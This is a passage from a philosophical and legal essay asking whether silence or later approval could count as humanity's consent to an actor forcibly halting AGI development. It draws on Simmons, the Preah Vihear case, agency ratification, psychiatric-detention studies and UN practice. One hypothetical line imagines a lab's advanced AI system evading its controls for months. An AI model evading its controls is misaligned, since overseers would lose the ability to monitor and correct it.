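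Simmons may apply this last condition too strictly. He does not limit it to punishments, and thinks that losing home, family and friends is bad enough to stop continued residence from counting as consent, even if a state offered every citizen help to emigrate. If harm from any source counts, and ending the halt really would lead to extinction, then nobody could tacitly consent to the halt, because refusing it would be fatal. Yet a patient who will die without an operation can still consent to it. The danger an arrangement is meant to prevent should probably not count against consent to it, but any harm the actor adds should.

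Simmons's definition implies that an objection must be able to change something, though he doesn't list this as a separate condition, since the chairman has no right to move the meeting until the directors give him one. The halt also fails this condition, because the actor will enforce the regime whatever people say.

### Behaviour that looks like agreement

An advocate might infer consent from what people do rather than from their silence. Simmons warns that this has misled political theorists for three hundred years. He distinguishes signs of consent, which express an intention to agree, from acts that only loosely "imply" it. Some of these acts show that a person would have agreed if asked, which is hypothetical consent. Others would be foolish unless the person were ready to agree, such as telling friends that only an idiot would refuse. Others bind a person as though he had agreed, as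 when someone joins a baseball game and has to accept the umpire's decisions.

The baseball case fits the halt best, since everyone the halt saves benefits from it. Simmons thinks that if accepting benefits creates duties, they come from fairness or gratitude, and that calling them consent is confusing. The comparison is also loose, because a player chooses to join the game, while nobody would get to choose whether to receive the halt's protection.

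A person can approve of an action without consenting to it. Simmons distinguishes consent as an attitude from consent as something that occurs, and only the second creates rights and duties. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, a summary of his 1976 paper, includes the example of a director who stays silent because she is embarrassed to be the only objector. She has agreed without approving, whereas a director who would love the new meeting time but had left the room has approved without agreeing. Even if every silent person on Earth privately welcomed the halt, they could all have approved of it without consenting.

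Simmons concludes that hardly anyone has tacitly consented even to an ordinary government. He considers a better arrangement from Plato's *Crito*, where any adult citizen who dislikes the laws of Athens may leave with all his property, and those who stay count as having agreed. He doubts that even this would be enough, because people can't take their homes and friends with them. An advocate of the halt might argue that the regime would therefore be no worse off than most states on consent. But most states have other grounds for their authority, such as elections, long-established law or the services they provide, and the regime would have few of these on its first day.

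Cíbik (2022) does not accept Simmons's verdict. His *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* drops the appeal to residence and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent, which he thinks can become a key part of a theory of legitimacy. The halt would do better on this definition, at least if few people resisted. But the definition would still need a way to distinguish people who see no reason to dissent from people who are afraid to. Otherwise, a police state that effectively suppressed dissent would count among the most legitimate governments.

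### Acquiescence between states

States often leave one another's claims unanswered for decades, so international law has a doctrine, called acquiescence, that treats silence as acceptance if a protest was possible and called for. In the leading case, the International Court of Justice (1962), the United Nations court for disputes between states, ruled on Preah Vihear, a temple claimed by both Cambodia and Thailand.

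In 1904 Siam, as Thailand was then called, signed a treaty with France, which ruled Cambodia as a protectorate. The frontier in that area was to follow the watershed, the line between river basins. Siam lacked the means to make its own maps and asked French officers to draw them. Their map put the temple in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that the true watershed would have put it in Thailand, and that the joint commission on the frontier had never approved the map.

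The court agreed that the map had no binding force when the French printed it. But France sent out about 160 sets of the maps, fifty of them for the Siamese government, and the interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies for provincial governors. No Siamese official objected. The court held that the circumstances called for a reaction within a reasonable time, and that Siam had accepted the map by not reacting. It cited a Latin maxim that a person who keeps silent seems to consent if he ought to have spoken and could have.

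Thailand's later conduct weakened its case. Its own survey in 1934–35 found that the map did not follow the watershed, yet two years later its survey department produced a map that still showed the temple in Cambodia. In 1947 it complained to a conciliation commission about several other parts of the frontier, but not this one. It did not challenge the map with France or Cambodia until 1958. By then, the court said, Thailand had enjoyed the benefits of a stable frontier for fifty years and could no longer deny having agreed to it. *The Incident of 1911* (Roth, 2023) notes that the ruling rested on Thailand's acceptance of the map, and that Thailand had strenuously disputed accepting it.

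Under the maxim, silence counts as consent only if the silent party should have spoken and could have, and the second condition is harder to judge. In 1930 Prince Damrong of Siam visited the temple of Preah Vihear, where the French Resident received him under the French flag. The International Court of Justice found that this clearly demanded a reaction and that Siam's failure to react amounted to tacit recognition. Judge Wellington Koo dissented, quoting the prince's daughter, who had gone with him, as saying that protests only gave the French an excuse to seize more territory. Her explanation is believable, because French gunboats had forced Siam to give up land in 1893. It is less convincing for 1947, when Siam complained about the rest of the frontier, but not the temple, to a commission with three neutral members.

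Later law has kept both parts of the maxim. In a 2008 case between Malaysia and Singapore over the island of Pedra Branca, the International Court of Justice said that silence can amount to consent, but only if the other state's conduct calls for a response. The International Law Commission, a UN body of experts that drafts statements of international law, reached a similar position in 2018 on customary law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. It concluded that failure to react over time can be evidence that states accept a practice as law, provided they were able to react and the circumstances called for it. A critic in the drafting debates feared that even this wording would burden states that lack the means to follow and answer everything others do.

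The commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) deal with silence after a wrong. Under Article 45, a state can no longer pursue a claim if it has validly waived it, or if its conduct shows that it has validly acquiesced in the claim's lapse. According to the commission's commentary, the passing of time is not enough by itself, and coercion can make a waiver invalid. The article covers only the loss of claims, so a country that never complained about its ruined data centres might lose its claim to compensation without giving the actor a right to ruin more of them.

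A worldwide halt would obviously call for a reaction, so a government that could safely protest but said nothing for twenty years would be in a weak position. The court's treatment of Thailand suggests that such a government should state in writing that it obeys the regime under protest. In 1947 Thailand gave the conciliation commission a map that showed the temple in Cambodia. Thailand claimed it had done so only because no other map was as convenient, and the court replied that it could have used the map with a reservation about its accuracy. The court also gave weight to the need for stable and final frontiers. A similar argument would favour the regime more the longer it lasted, whatever people had thought of it at the start.

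### Acting first

A fait accompli is a change imposed so quickly that others can only accept it or make sacrifices to reverse it. It requires no answer from anyone, whereas a request for permission can be refused and a threat works only if the other side gives in. It also leaves the victim to decide whether the loss is worth starting a war over.

In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 occasions between 1918 and 2016 on which a state seized territory in this way, compared with 13 on which a publicly declared threat led another state to hand territory over. Governments that wanted another state's land thus usually took it without getting even a forced "yes" first, and hoped they would be allowed to keep it.

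Not all of the seizures lasted. Argentina took the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain took them back in June. India took Goa from Portugal in December 1961 and has kept it. Portugal protested and did not recognise the change until 1974, after a revolution had replaced its government, so India held Goa for thirteen years without Portugal's consent. If Portugal had been too weak or too busy to protest, India would still have held Goa, and a historian looking only at the lack of a Portuguese attack could not have told whether Portugal had protested.

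States that use this method tend to pick targets their victims won't think worth a war. The victims' restraint is strong evidence of how harmful they expect a war to be, but little evidence of what they think is right. The halt is a larger target, and governments would care about it a great deal. But an actor strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would also make the halt very hard to reverse, and some of the damage would be permanent.

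### Refusing to recognise

Governments that cannot reverse a seizure of territory can still declare that they do not accept it, so that silence is not taken as acceptance. In January 1932, after Japan's army had occupied Manchuria, in northeastern China, US Secretary of State Henry Stimson told Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any situation, treaty or agreement brought about by breaking the 1928 pact in which they had renounced war. This became known as the Stimson doctrine, and the League of Nations adopted a similar policy that March. Japan set up a puppet state in Manchuria anyway, left the League and held the territory until its defeat in 1945.

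One of the longest refusals to recognize an annexation followed the Soviet Union's takeover of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. Sweden accepted the annexation, but the United States and many other countries did not, and Baltic diplomats kept their offices in Washington for half a century. The refusal did not obviously shorten the occupation, but it had effects in 1991, when most governments treated the three countries as old states that had continued to exist in law under Soviet control and were now resuming their independence. Estonia and Latvia gave citizenship automatically only to people who had held it before the annexation and to their descendants. This left out most of those who had moved there under Soviet rule, and it affected hundreds of thousands of residents.

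After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, the UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to call on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. Western governments restricted trade and investment there. Russia still held the peninsula in 2025, when news reports described an American peace proposal under which the United States would recognise it as Russian. Governments can give up their refusal to recognise an annexation as part of a deal, and the people whose land it concerns may have no say.

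In these cases, refusing to recognise a seizure did not undo it, but it did preserve a claim, so the seizing state could not cite the world's silence as evidence that the matter was closed. That may help a great deal if circumstances change, as they did for the Baltic states, but it may do little for people who die before then.

The method also depended on governments that the seizing state could not easily punish. Washington could protest on behalf of Estonians, who could not safely do so under Soviet rule. The halt would affect everyone, including Washington and Beijing, so there might be no outsider who could safely object for the others. Governments could still issue a joint refusal on the first day, if the actor tolerated it. They could even obey the ban on AGI because they thought it wise, while denying that the actor had any right to impose it. If the actor punished such statements,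 it would destroy the best evidence it could have that other governments' silence meant anything.

### How much silence proves

Silence that is not an act of consent may still be evidence of what people think. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people who disagree also stay silent.

Suppose an observer thinks a given person is equally likely to approve or disapprove of the halt. People who approve have little reason to speak, so 95% of them say nothing. People who disapprove are free to complain, and only 20% of them say nothing. Out of 1,000 people, 475 would approve silently and 100 would disapprove silently. Learning that someone is silent therefore raises the chance that she approves from 50% to 475/575, or about 83%.

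Now suppose fear keeps 90% of the opponents quiet. The silent group contains the same 475 supporters along with 450 opponents, so the chance that a silent person approves is 475/925, or about 51%. If every opponent is afraid to speak, silence becomes slight evidence against approval, because only supporters speak.

| Share of opponents who stay silent | Silent supporters | Silent opponents | Chance that a silent person approves |
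|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 475 | 100 | 83% |
| 90% | 475 | 450 | 51% |
| 100% | 475 | 500 | 49% |

An actor who ignored fear could badly overestimate approval. In the second case, 925 of the 1,000 people are silent. An actor who assumed that only 20% of opponents keep quiet would conclude that about 97% of people approve, when only half do. A sincere actor could make this mistake, and quiet streets and polite governments would seem to confirm it.

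Even when people are not afraid to object, silence is weaker evidence of consent if many of them have no opinion. Suppose there are 300 supporters, 300 opponents and 400 people who have never thought about the issue. At the rates in the first row, 745 people stay silent, and 285 of them (38%) are supporters. Many voters expect AI to cause extinction and still rank other issues above it, which suggests that the group with no opinion could be large. If one threat were keeping 190 governments quiet, their silence would not be 190 separate pieces of evidence. The same caution applies to the Security Council's silence after some military interventions and to people's obedience after a coup.

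Hume imagined the extreme case, a usurper who has ruled for ten or twelve years with such disciplined troops that nobody has rebelled or even murmured. The people hate what he did, and when their old prince returns with an army, they greet him with joy. Hume also explained how a ruler can stay safe when even his own agents may want him gone. The ruler prevents his enemies from communicating openly, and not knowing one another's intentions keeps them afraid, so each person's silence helps to keep the others silent.

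Anyone who can enforce a halt against every government on Earth is close to this position, even with good intentions and no secret police. People may keep quiet because they fear punishment or because they see no point in objecting to something they can't change, and the calculation is the same either way. A promise not to punish critics would help only if people believed it, and nobody could hold the actor to it. The more completely the actor has won, the closer the chance that people consent falls to the observer's initial 50%. Silence would be informative only if the actor gave critics a safe way to speak and some real prospect of changing the regime.

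## What can approval given afterwards do for an act already done?

Suppose that ten years after the halt the actor holds a worldwide vote. The count is honest, nobody is afraid to vote no, and 80% of voters approve of what the actor did. An actor with that much power might never hold such a vote, or might shape its result. But even if the vote were held fairly, it is unclear what the approval would change.

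### Four effects of a later yes

A woman takes her neighbour's car without asking because she has to get an injured child to hospital. That evening the neighbour tells her it was fine. His approval might have any of four effects:

- It gives her permission all along, so that she did nothing wrong when she drove off.
- It waives his complaint, so that she no longer owes him an apology or the cost of the petrol.
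- It is evidence that she judged the situation well.
- It authorizes her to take the car again next time.

He may waive his complaint and still think she should have rung his doorbell. He may also think she was right but not want her to have the car tomorrow.

*Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo 2022) gives the example of someone who needs to borrow a car to catch a flight. The owner's consent releases him from his duty not to take it. Consent given the next day is too late to do this, because he has already kept or broken the duty. If he broke it, he acquired new duties to apologise and to repair any damage, and the owner can still release him from those. Forgiveness similarly leaves the original wrong in place, since anyone who says "I forgive you" grants that there was something to forgive.

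Later approval can therefore plausibly waive a complaint. Each voter in the imagined referendum can give up only his own complaint about the act and the ten years of the regime so far, so the complaints of the 20% who voted no still stand. People who die between the act and the vote, about 620 million at the daily death rate Bostrom uses, cannot waive anything.

### Why permission cannot wait for the vote

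An advocate of the halt may want the vote to serve both as a waiver and as proof that the act was permissible when it was done. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang argues that if consent beforehand can make an intervention permissible, consent afterwards can too. He thinks this could justify medical research in emergencies, where patients often cannot consent in advance.

The actor has to decide before anyone has voted, which is a problem for the view that later approval makes an act permissible from the start. Two worlds could be exactly alike until the tenth year, with the same evidence, the same act and the same regime. In one, the harvest is good and people vote to approve. In the other, there is a recession and they vote against. On this view, the first actor did nothing wrong and the second wronged billions of people, though both did the same thing for the same reasons. If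 a second vote in the fifteenth year withdrew the approval, the act would have to become wrong again, unless someone could explain why only the earlier vote counts.

A defender can answer that later events often change what is true of an earlier act. A shot fired on Monday becomes a killing only when the victim dies on Friday. But the death affects only what we call the shot, and perhaps how heavily we punish it. The gunman should not have fired, whether or not the victim died. If permissibility is meant to guide action, it has to depend on something people could in principle take into account when they act.

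The actor could instead rely on a forecast that people will approve. The justification would then be the forecast, and the later vote would only show whether it was accurate. The forecast must also be weighed against what people say now. Dougherty describes a woman, Bethany, who once agreed to let him cross her lawn but now objects. If her present refusal outweighs consent she actually gave, it would be odd if it did not also outweigh consent she has not yet given.

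Emergency patients are a better case for Chwang because they are unconscious and do not refuse. American regulators still do not rely on later consent to justify enrolling them. Since 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration has let researchers enrol such patients without consent only if the illness is life-threatening, the treatment offers the patient some prospect of benefit, and the researchers have consulted the community. The researchers must then inform the patient or the family as soon as they can, and either may end the patient's participation from then on.

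### A wager on the child's approval

Philosophers have discussed later approval mostly in connection with paternalism, which is interference with a person for her own good. Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin of the poker game) introduced "future-oriented consent" in *Paternalism* (1972). He suggested that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will one day see the wisdom of it. The idea both excuses parents and limits them, since they may not impose restrictions they have no reason to think the child will come to accept.

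Rosemary Carter went further in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), treating the right not to be interfered with as one its holder can give up after the interference as well as before it. If the person never consents, it can be enough that she is disposed to consent once she has the relevant information. Carter saw that an interference could produce the consent meant to justify it, as brainwashing does, and she tried to exclude such cases.

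Donald VanDeVeer criticised the reliance on later approval in *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986). A person may approve afterwards because someone has manipulated her, or stubbornly refuse to approve a rescue she would have wanted. His own test is whether she would have validly consented at the time if she had known the relevant circumstances and been able to deliberate normally. This avoids making permission depend on later events, but only by returning to hypothetical consent, which does little to answer people who are awake and refusing.

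Rawls had already denied that later acceptance is enough to justify an act. In his example, as retold in *Transforming Others* (Howard 2015), a psychiatrist is considering a treatment, such as shock therapy, that will replace a patient's philosophical beliefs with different ones. Afterwards she will sincerely endorse both the new beliefs and the treatment, but Rawls thinks this is irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist may go ahead. Howard explains that the justification is circular, because the psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying that she will be glad, and the only reason he can give for her gladness is that he will have treated her.

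Howard thinks Rawls rejects later approval too quickly. Education also changes people's values without their consent, and an adult who values music because of the piano lessons she hated can give reasons for valuing it that do not mention the lessons. Similarly, some people who grow up under the halt may approve of it because they have studied the evidence, and others because every school they attended taught them to.

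Even if the parental wager is sound, it assumes that the person deciding is a parent. Howard concentrates on parents partly to set aside the question of who has the authority to decide for someone else. The actor who halts AGI is not in a parent's position, and most of the people it decides for are adults.

### What patients said a year later

Some adults detained in psychiatric hospitals against their will later say the doctors were right. In *Mental Health and Law* (1975) Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law at Harvard, defended what he called the "thank you" theory of commitment. It holds, roughly, that the state may detain people only if they have a serious, treatable illness that has impaired their judgement, so that they could be expected to be grateful after successful treatment. Researchers have since asked patients whether they are grateful.

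Stefan Priebe and colleagues (2009), in *Patients' views and readmissions 1 year after involuntary hospitalisation*, followed 1,570 people whom English hospitals had admitted against their will. They interviewed half of them within a week of admission. A year later they reached 51% of that half, and 40% of those reached thought the admission had been justified.

A larger study by Priebe and colleagues (2010), *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*, covered 11 European countries. The results varied greatly between countries, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients.

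| Study | Interviewed in the first week | Interviewed again | Thought the admission was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, after one year | About 785 of 1,570 | About 400 | 40% |
| 11 countries, after one month | 2,326 | 1,809 | 39% to 71%, by country |
| 11 countries, after three months | 2,326 | 1,613 | 46% to 86%, by country |

Many patients did not give a second interview, which makes the percentages uncertain. In the English study the researchers interviewed only about a quarter of the patients after a year. The 160 or so who approved were 10% of everyone admitted, so the true approval rate could be anywhere from 10%, if all the patients they missed disapproved, to about 85%, if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but patients who are still angry with a hospital may well avoid its researchers. In the European study 31% of patients had dropped out by the third month, so some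 of the apparent rise in approval could come from critics leaving.

People can also come to agree that their detention was necessary without being thankful for it. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (William Gardner and colleagues, 1999) found that about half the patients who denied at admission that they needed to be in hospital later said they had needed it. They still felt as coerced as before, and did not seem grateful.

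The results give Stone's theory mixed support. Later approval is common enough that doctors have some reason to expect it. But in the English study, fewer than half of the patients who answered approved, and doctors could not have reliably predicted which ones would. The variation between countries suggests that approval depends partly on the law and on how staff treat people. In England, patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve a year later. If that carries over to the halt, people's approval would depend a good deal on how the regime had treated them since, which is another reason not to read it as a judgment of the act alone.

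The halt also lacks the feature that makes psychiatric detention defensible, an illness that impairs judgement. Someone who reads the evidence about AGI and rejects it is not ill. If 40% of such people came to approve of the halt after a year, the other 60% would still have a complaint, and nobody could answer it by citing a diagnosis.

### Glad that it happened

Approval might still be evidence that the act was right. People often reason this way about their own choices. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) wonders whether to spend an evening working on a paper or at the cinema. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should. She thinks this reasoning is good, but that the same kind of reasoning fails badly in other cases.

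One of her examples is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad, quite reasonably, that she did not wait. She should still wait, because having a child so young will make her life much harder, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which holds that if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something, and you will not then be worse informed or a worse judge, you should prefer it now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth does not change. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, which does change. The mother's later preference is reasonable because she has a child to love, but it would not be reasonable for the girl, who has no child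 yet.

In Harman's view, being glad of a choice is normally some evidence that it was right, but several things can defeat that evidence. The gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The strength of the feeling is no guide either. Harman imagines Mary, who is barely managing with four children and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family worse off. If Mary had the fifth child, she would be far more passionately glad of that than she would ever be of having stopped at four.

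Within a few decades, the halt would have changed almost everyone's attachments by changing what jobs they did, whom they met and which children they had. A man of forty who is glad that the actor stopped AGI may be glad mainly because he would not otherwise have met his wife. People would be glad of their lives for the same kind of reason in a world where someone had built AGI and it had gone well. Their gladness in either world is therefore weak evidence of which world was the better choice.

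An advocate could point out that if AGI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to be glad, but the survivors' approval does not show that it would have. Howard's approach can't settle the matter either. She thinks that gladness about one course of action is never enough, and that people should compare the attitudes they would have under each alternative. If someone would reasonably be glad of an action and would reasonably have regretted its omission, that can help to justify it. But if AGI would have gone well, people would probably have been glad of that too, and if it would have killed everyone, no one would have been left to regret it.

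Harman assumes that being deaf is worse than hearing, and treats parents' later love for a deaf child as another case where gladness misleads. Howard doubts the assumption, and thinks attitudes formed by a life-changing experience can still count if one looks at the alternatives. She finds a clearer warning in the story of an old circus clown whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The clown approved and blessed his father's memory. His approval is suspect because he had few other lives open to him after the injury, and people often come to prefer what they can still have, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. People who can no longer have AGI may likewise decide that they never wanted it.

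Even sincere approval may cover only the outcome. Howard gives the example of a father who gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy about the money without thinking the father was right to gamble. Similarly, a person could be happy to be alive and well after ten years of the halt and still think the actor had no right to risk a war to bring it about.

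Approval given afterwards is better evidence that an act was justified if people can point to facts that have since come to light. Suppose investigators open the files of a disabled laboratory and find that its most advanced system had been evading its controls for months. People who then say the actor was right to disable the laboratory are responding to a relevant fact. Anyone who can understand the files has better evidence than the approval, but many people can't judge technical records, and for them the considered opinion of people who can is useful. That opinion supports the claim that the act was justified, which is different from the claim that anyone consented to it.

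### Affirming what nobody should have chosen

R. Jay Wallace argues in *The View from Here* (2013) that attachments commit us to affirming parts of the past, as well as making gladness reasonable. If a mother affirms her child's existence without reservation, he thinks, she is committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it, including her decision to have a child at fourteen. She can still see that the decision was unjustified, but she can no longer wish, all things considered, that she had decided differently.

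He extends this to people in rich countries, who value careers and pursuits they could not have had without deep social inequalities. If they affirm those lives, they seem committed to affirming conditions they ought to deplore. On this view, people who love their lives under the halt could not fully regret it, even if they were convinced it was a crime.

Wallace seems to ask too much of affirmation, at least for many people. A man whose parents met as refugees can be glad that he exists and still wish the war had never happened, because his gladness is about his own life and his wish takes everyone else into account. Others cannot honestly wish away the events that gave them their children, and Wallace describes them well. He treats whether people can regret a decision as a separate question from whether it was justified. On his account, sincere approval after the halt is easier to expect,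 even if nobody had lied to the voters or frightened them. This makes the approval less informative about whether the halt was justified.

### Ratification in the law of agency

In the law of agency, which governs people (agents) who act for others (principals), later approval can take effect from the time of the earlier act. The American Law Institute, an organisation of US lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes authoritative summaries of the law, defines ratification as affirming another person's earlier act, which then has effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". If a gallery assistant sells a painting she had no authority to sell and the owner later approves, the sale binds the owner from the day she made it, an effect lawyers call relation back.

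Relation back settles who owes what to whom. The assistant still exceeded her authority that morning, though the owner normally can't sue her for it after ratifying what she did. So the law does not show that later approval can make a wrong act never have been wrong. But courts have worked out the conditions for ratification over centuries of disputes, and those conditions are a useful test of what humanity could ratify.

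A principal can ratify an act only if the actor acted, or claimed to act, for the principal, although American law also allows ratification if the agent kept the relationship secret. The American Law Institute reports a case in which a federal appeals court found that businesses could not ratify a marketing company's unlawful text message, even though it might have benefited them, because the company had not been their agent or claimed to be. An actor who halted AGI in humanity's name could pass this test, but a company that did it to cripple its competitors would probably fail.

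The principal must also know the material facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification* requires a conscious decision to approve, made with full knowledge of all the relevant events. For the halt, the relevant facts would include how close any laboratory was to AGI, what the actor knew, whom the act killed or ruined, and what else the actor could have tried. The actor would hold much of this information, so humanity could meet the condition only if the actor opened its records to people it did not control.

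Ratification must cover the whole transaction. Under the North Carolina instruction in the UNC School of Government's *Agency*, a principal who has discovered the facts may not accept part of a deal and reject the rest. Deborah DeMott, chief drafter of the American Law Institute's current restatement of agency law, explains why in *Ratification*. If principals could pick out the parts they liked, the other side would be bound to a contract it never made. A principal who ratifies a contract also takes on responsibility for any lies the agent told to get it. In the same way, people who ratified the act could not approve of the resulting safety while disowning the sabotage used to achieve it.

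Keeping the benefit of an unauthorized deal can count as ratifying it, but DeMott notes that the principal may have had a separate right to the benefit. In one case she describes, a lawyer settled a client's accident claim for $25,000 without authority and ran off with the money. The client recovered the same sum from a fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that he had thereby ratified the settlement, but the court was not persuaded. For similar reasons, going on living after an act that saved everyone's lives is weak evidence of ratifying it. People have a right to their lives that does not come from the actor, and they cannot give back the benefit to show that they disapprove.

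DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option, because the principal can wait to see whether the deal turns out well while the other party does not know whether it will be binding. Legal systems limit this power in different ways. In the United States, the other party may withdraw before the principal ratifies, and ratification has no effect if circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to others. In Germany, the other party can demand an answer, and silence for two weeks counts as a refusal. Under that rule, if an actor asked the world to ratify the halt and heard nothing, the world would be treated as having refused.

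These limits would matter especially to victims of the halt. A statute of the US territory of Guam, *18 GCA § 20210* (published by PolicyRisk), forbids making an unauthorized act retroactively valid when this would prejudice third persons who have not consented. When an agent has committed a wrong rather than made a contract, ratification leaves the victim's claim intact and makes the principal liable as well. If humanity ratified the halt on these terms, it would become liable for the ruined data centres and the hospitals' lost equipment.

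The principal's approval doesn't always clear the agent either. In an example DeMott cites, an agent lends his principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt. The principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover some of the money. This affirms the loan, but under American law it does not release the agent, because the principal was only avoiding a further loss. Many people might vote to keep the halt in place because they feared that ending it suddenly would start a dangerous race. Much like that principal, they would be trying to avoid further harm, so their votes would not excuse the actor.

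### People born later, and the years to come

A principal cannot ratify something done before it existed. In the English case *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), three men ordered wine on behalf of a hotel company they had not yet formed. Once formed, the company approved the order and used up the wine, then failed. The court made the men pay for the wine themselves, because they had no principal when they ordered it.

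Like the company, people born after the act cannot ratify it for themselves. Children alive on the day are a harder case. DeMott reports that American law requires the principal only to exist at the time of the act and be competent when ratifying, whereas English and Scottish law also require competence at the time of the act. A girl who was ten when the halt began could ratify it at eighteen under the American rule but not under the English one. The American rule seems fairer to her, since it gives her a say she would otherwise never have.

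An advocate might answer that the principal is humanity, which existed throughout, just as a company remains the same company when its shareholders change. But humanity has no equivalent of a company's board or its rules for what counts as a company decision, so no one can tell whether humanity has ratified anything until somebody has settled who may speak for it.

People born later can still accept the regime from now on. American courts let a new company adopt a contract that its founders made, and the company is bound from the day it does so. A 25-year-old born under the halt could adopt the ban on AGI in the same way, without pretending that she had agreed to the act.

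She would then be giving ordinary authority for the future, which has its own conditions. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent acts subject to the principal's control, and the principal can revoke the agent's authority regardless of any earlier agreement. A regime designed so that nobody can leave it does not meet these conditions. A vote to approve it permanently would also approve acts that nobody had yet done, and DeMott says that open-ended consent is not effective as ratification.

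The same rules have one exception that an advocate could use. They allow an irrevocable power if someone grants it to protect another person's property or to secure a duty owed apart from the agency, as when a borrower gives a lender power to sell a house if the loan goes unpaid. People might owe one another a duty not to build AGI, and might make the enforcer's power irrevocable so that nobody could back out. That would be a real agreement, but the power depends on someone having granted it, so people who voted for it could not make their children parties to it, any more than the father Locke describes could by agreeing for his son.

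## Has the United Nations approved unauthorized military interventions after the fact?

Humanity has no board of directors that could ratify a halt, but almost every state belongs to the United Nations, whose Security Council can authorize the use of force. If later approval can authorize an act on a world scale, there should be examples in the Council's record. Since 1945, states have often used force without the Council's permission. The Council praised some of these interventions and condemned others, but in the largest cases it took over managing the aftermath without judging the intervention itself.

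### Whether permission can come late

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two exceptions. A state may defend itself against an armed attack, and the Security Council may authorize force if it finds a threat to international peace. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. The Council has no army, so it usually authorizes willing states to use "all necessary means" for a stated purpose.

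Under Article 53 of the UN Charter, regional organizations may take no enforcement action "without the authorization of the Security Council". The article does not state that the authorization must come first, and lawyers have argued for sixty years about whether it must.

Vinuesa (2009), in *Present Problems of the Use of Force in International Law*, a report for an association of international lawyers, takes the traditional view that the Security Council must authorize force before it is used. On this view, an authorization lifts a prohibition, so, like consent given the next day, it comes too late once someone has broken the rule. The Council is also supposed to control the operations it authorizes and receive reports on them, and it cannot control an operation that is already over.

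The opposite view dates from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Organization of American States recommended a naval quarantine of Cuba. Leonard Meeker, a US State Department lawyer, argued that authorization need not come beforehand and that the Security Council had in effect given it by letting the quarantine continue. Vinuesa thinks this reading of Article 53 would be hard to tolerate today. Its main weakness is that the United States could have vetoed any resolution against the quarantine, so on Meeker's argument a permanent member can authorize its own side's operations by stopping the Council from objecting.

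A more cautious version has won some official support. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN Secretary-General said that regional bodies should always seek authorization but could, in urgent cases, seek it after an operation had begun. The African Union took a similar position in 2005. Under this version the intervener must ask for approval, and silence does not count as approval. UN members did not adopt it at their 2005 summit, and it would cover only regional organizations. The actor behind the halt is unlikely to be one.

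### West Africa

Civil war broke out in Liberia at the end of 1989. By August 1990 it had killed about 5,000 people and driven more than half the population from their homes. The Security Council was occupied with Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) sent about 4,000 troops, most of them Nigerian, without asking the Council for authorization. It called them peacekeepers, but within two days they were fighting one of the factions, and they were the first force in the war to bomb from the air.

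The Council first responded five months later, during a ceasefire, when its president commended the West African efforts. By November 1992 the fighting had resumed. The Council then unanimously adopted Resolution 788, in which it commended ECOWAS "for its efforts to restore peace, security and stability in Liberia". It also imposed an arms embargo that exempted the West African troops.

This is about as close as the Council has come to ratifying an unauthorized intervention. Vinuesa takes the resolution as an endorsement of everything ECOWAS had done. Chesterman (2000) is more doubtful in *Just War or Just Peace?*, where he calls the Council's resolutions on Liberia largely retrospective and only arguably retroactive, meaning that they looked back on the intervention but may not have changed its legal status. He also finds the intervention's legal basis unclear, because Liberia's recognised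 president would have welcomed help against the rebels, but ECOWAS wanted to replace him. The interim president supported the operation, but the West African force had created his government and kept it in office.

Consent was stronger in Sierra Leone. After soldiers overthrew the elected president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, in May 1997, he asked for help from abroad. In October the Council adopted Resolution 1132, which authorized ECOWAS to enforce an embargo on oil and arms. In February 1998 the Nigerian-led force drove the military government out of the capital, which the Council had not authorized. Within weeks the Council welcomed the junta's fall, and in July it commended the West African role in Resolution 1181.

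Vinuesa offers two readings of Resolution 1132. It may have retroactively authorized the force that ECOWAS had already used, or it may have regularized an operation still in progress. Neither reading covers the February offensive, which came four months after the resolution and which the Council praised but did not authorize.

The Council came closer to explicit approval in the Central African Republic, where six African states had sent troops to supervise a peace agreement. In Resolution 1125 (August 1997), it approved "the continued conduct" of the mission and authorized the troops for three months to protect themselves and their freedom of movement, but the approval covered only the mission's future actions.

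In all three countries, someone with a claim to govern wanted the troops there. An actor who halted AI development worldwide would have no such invitation from most of the countries it affected.

### Kosovo

In 1998 the Council adopted three resolutions demanding an end to the violence in Kosovo, a mainly Albanian province of Yugoslavia. None authorized force, and Russia and China said so at the time. On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. Two days later Russia, Belarus and India proposed a resolution calling the bombing a flagrant violation of the Charter. It failed by 12 votes to 3, with only Russia, China and Namibia in favour.

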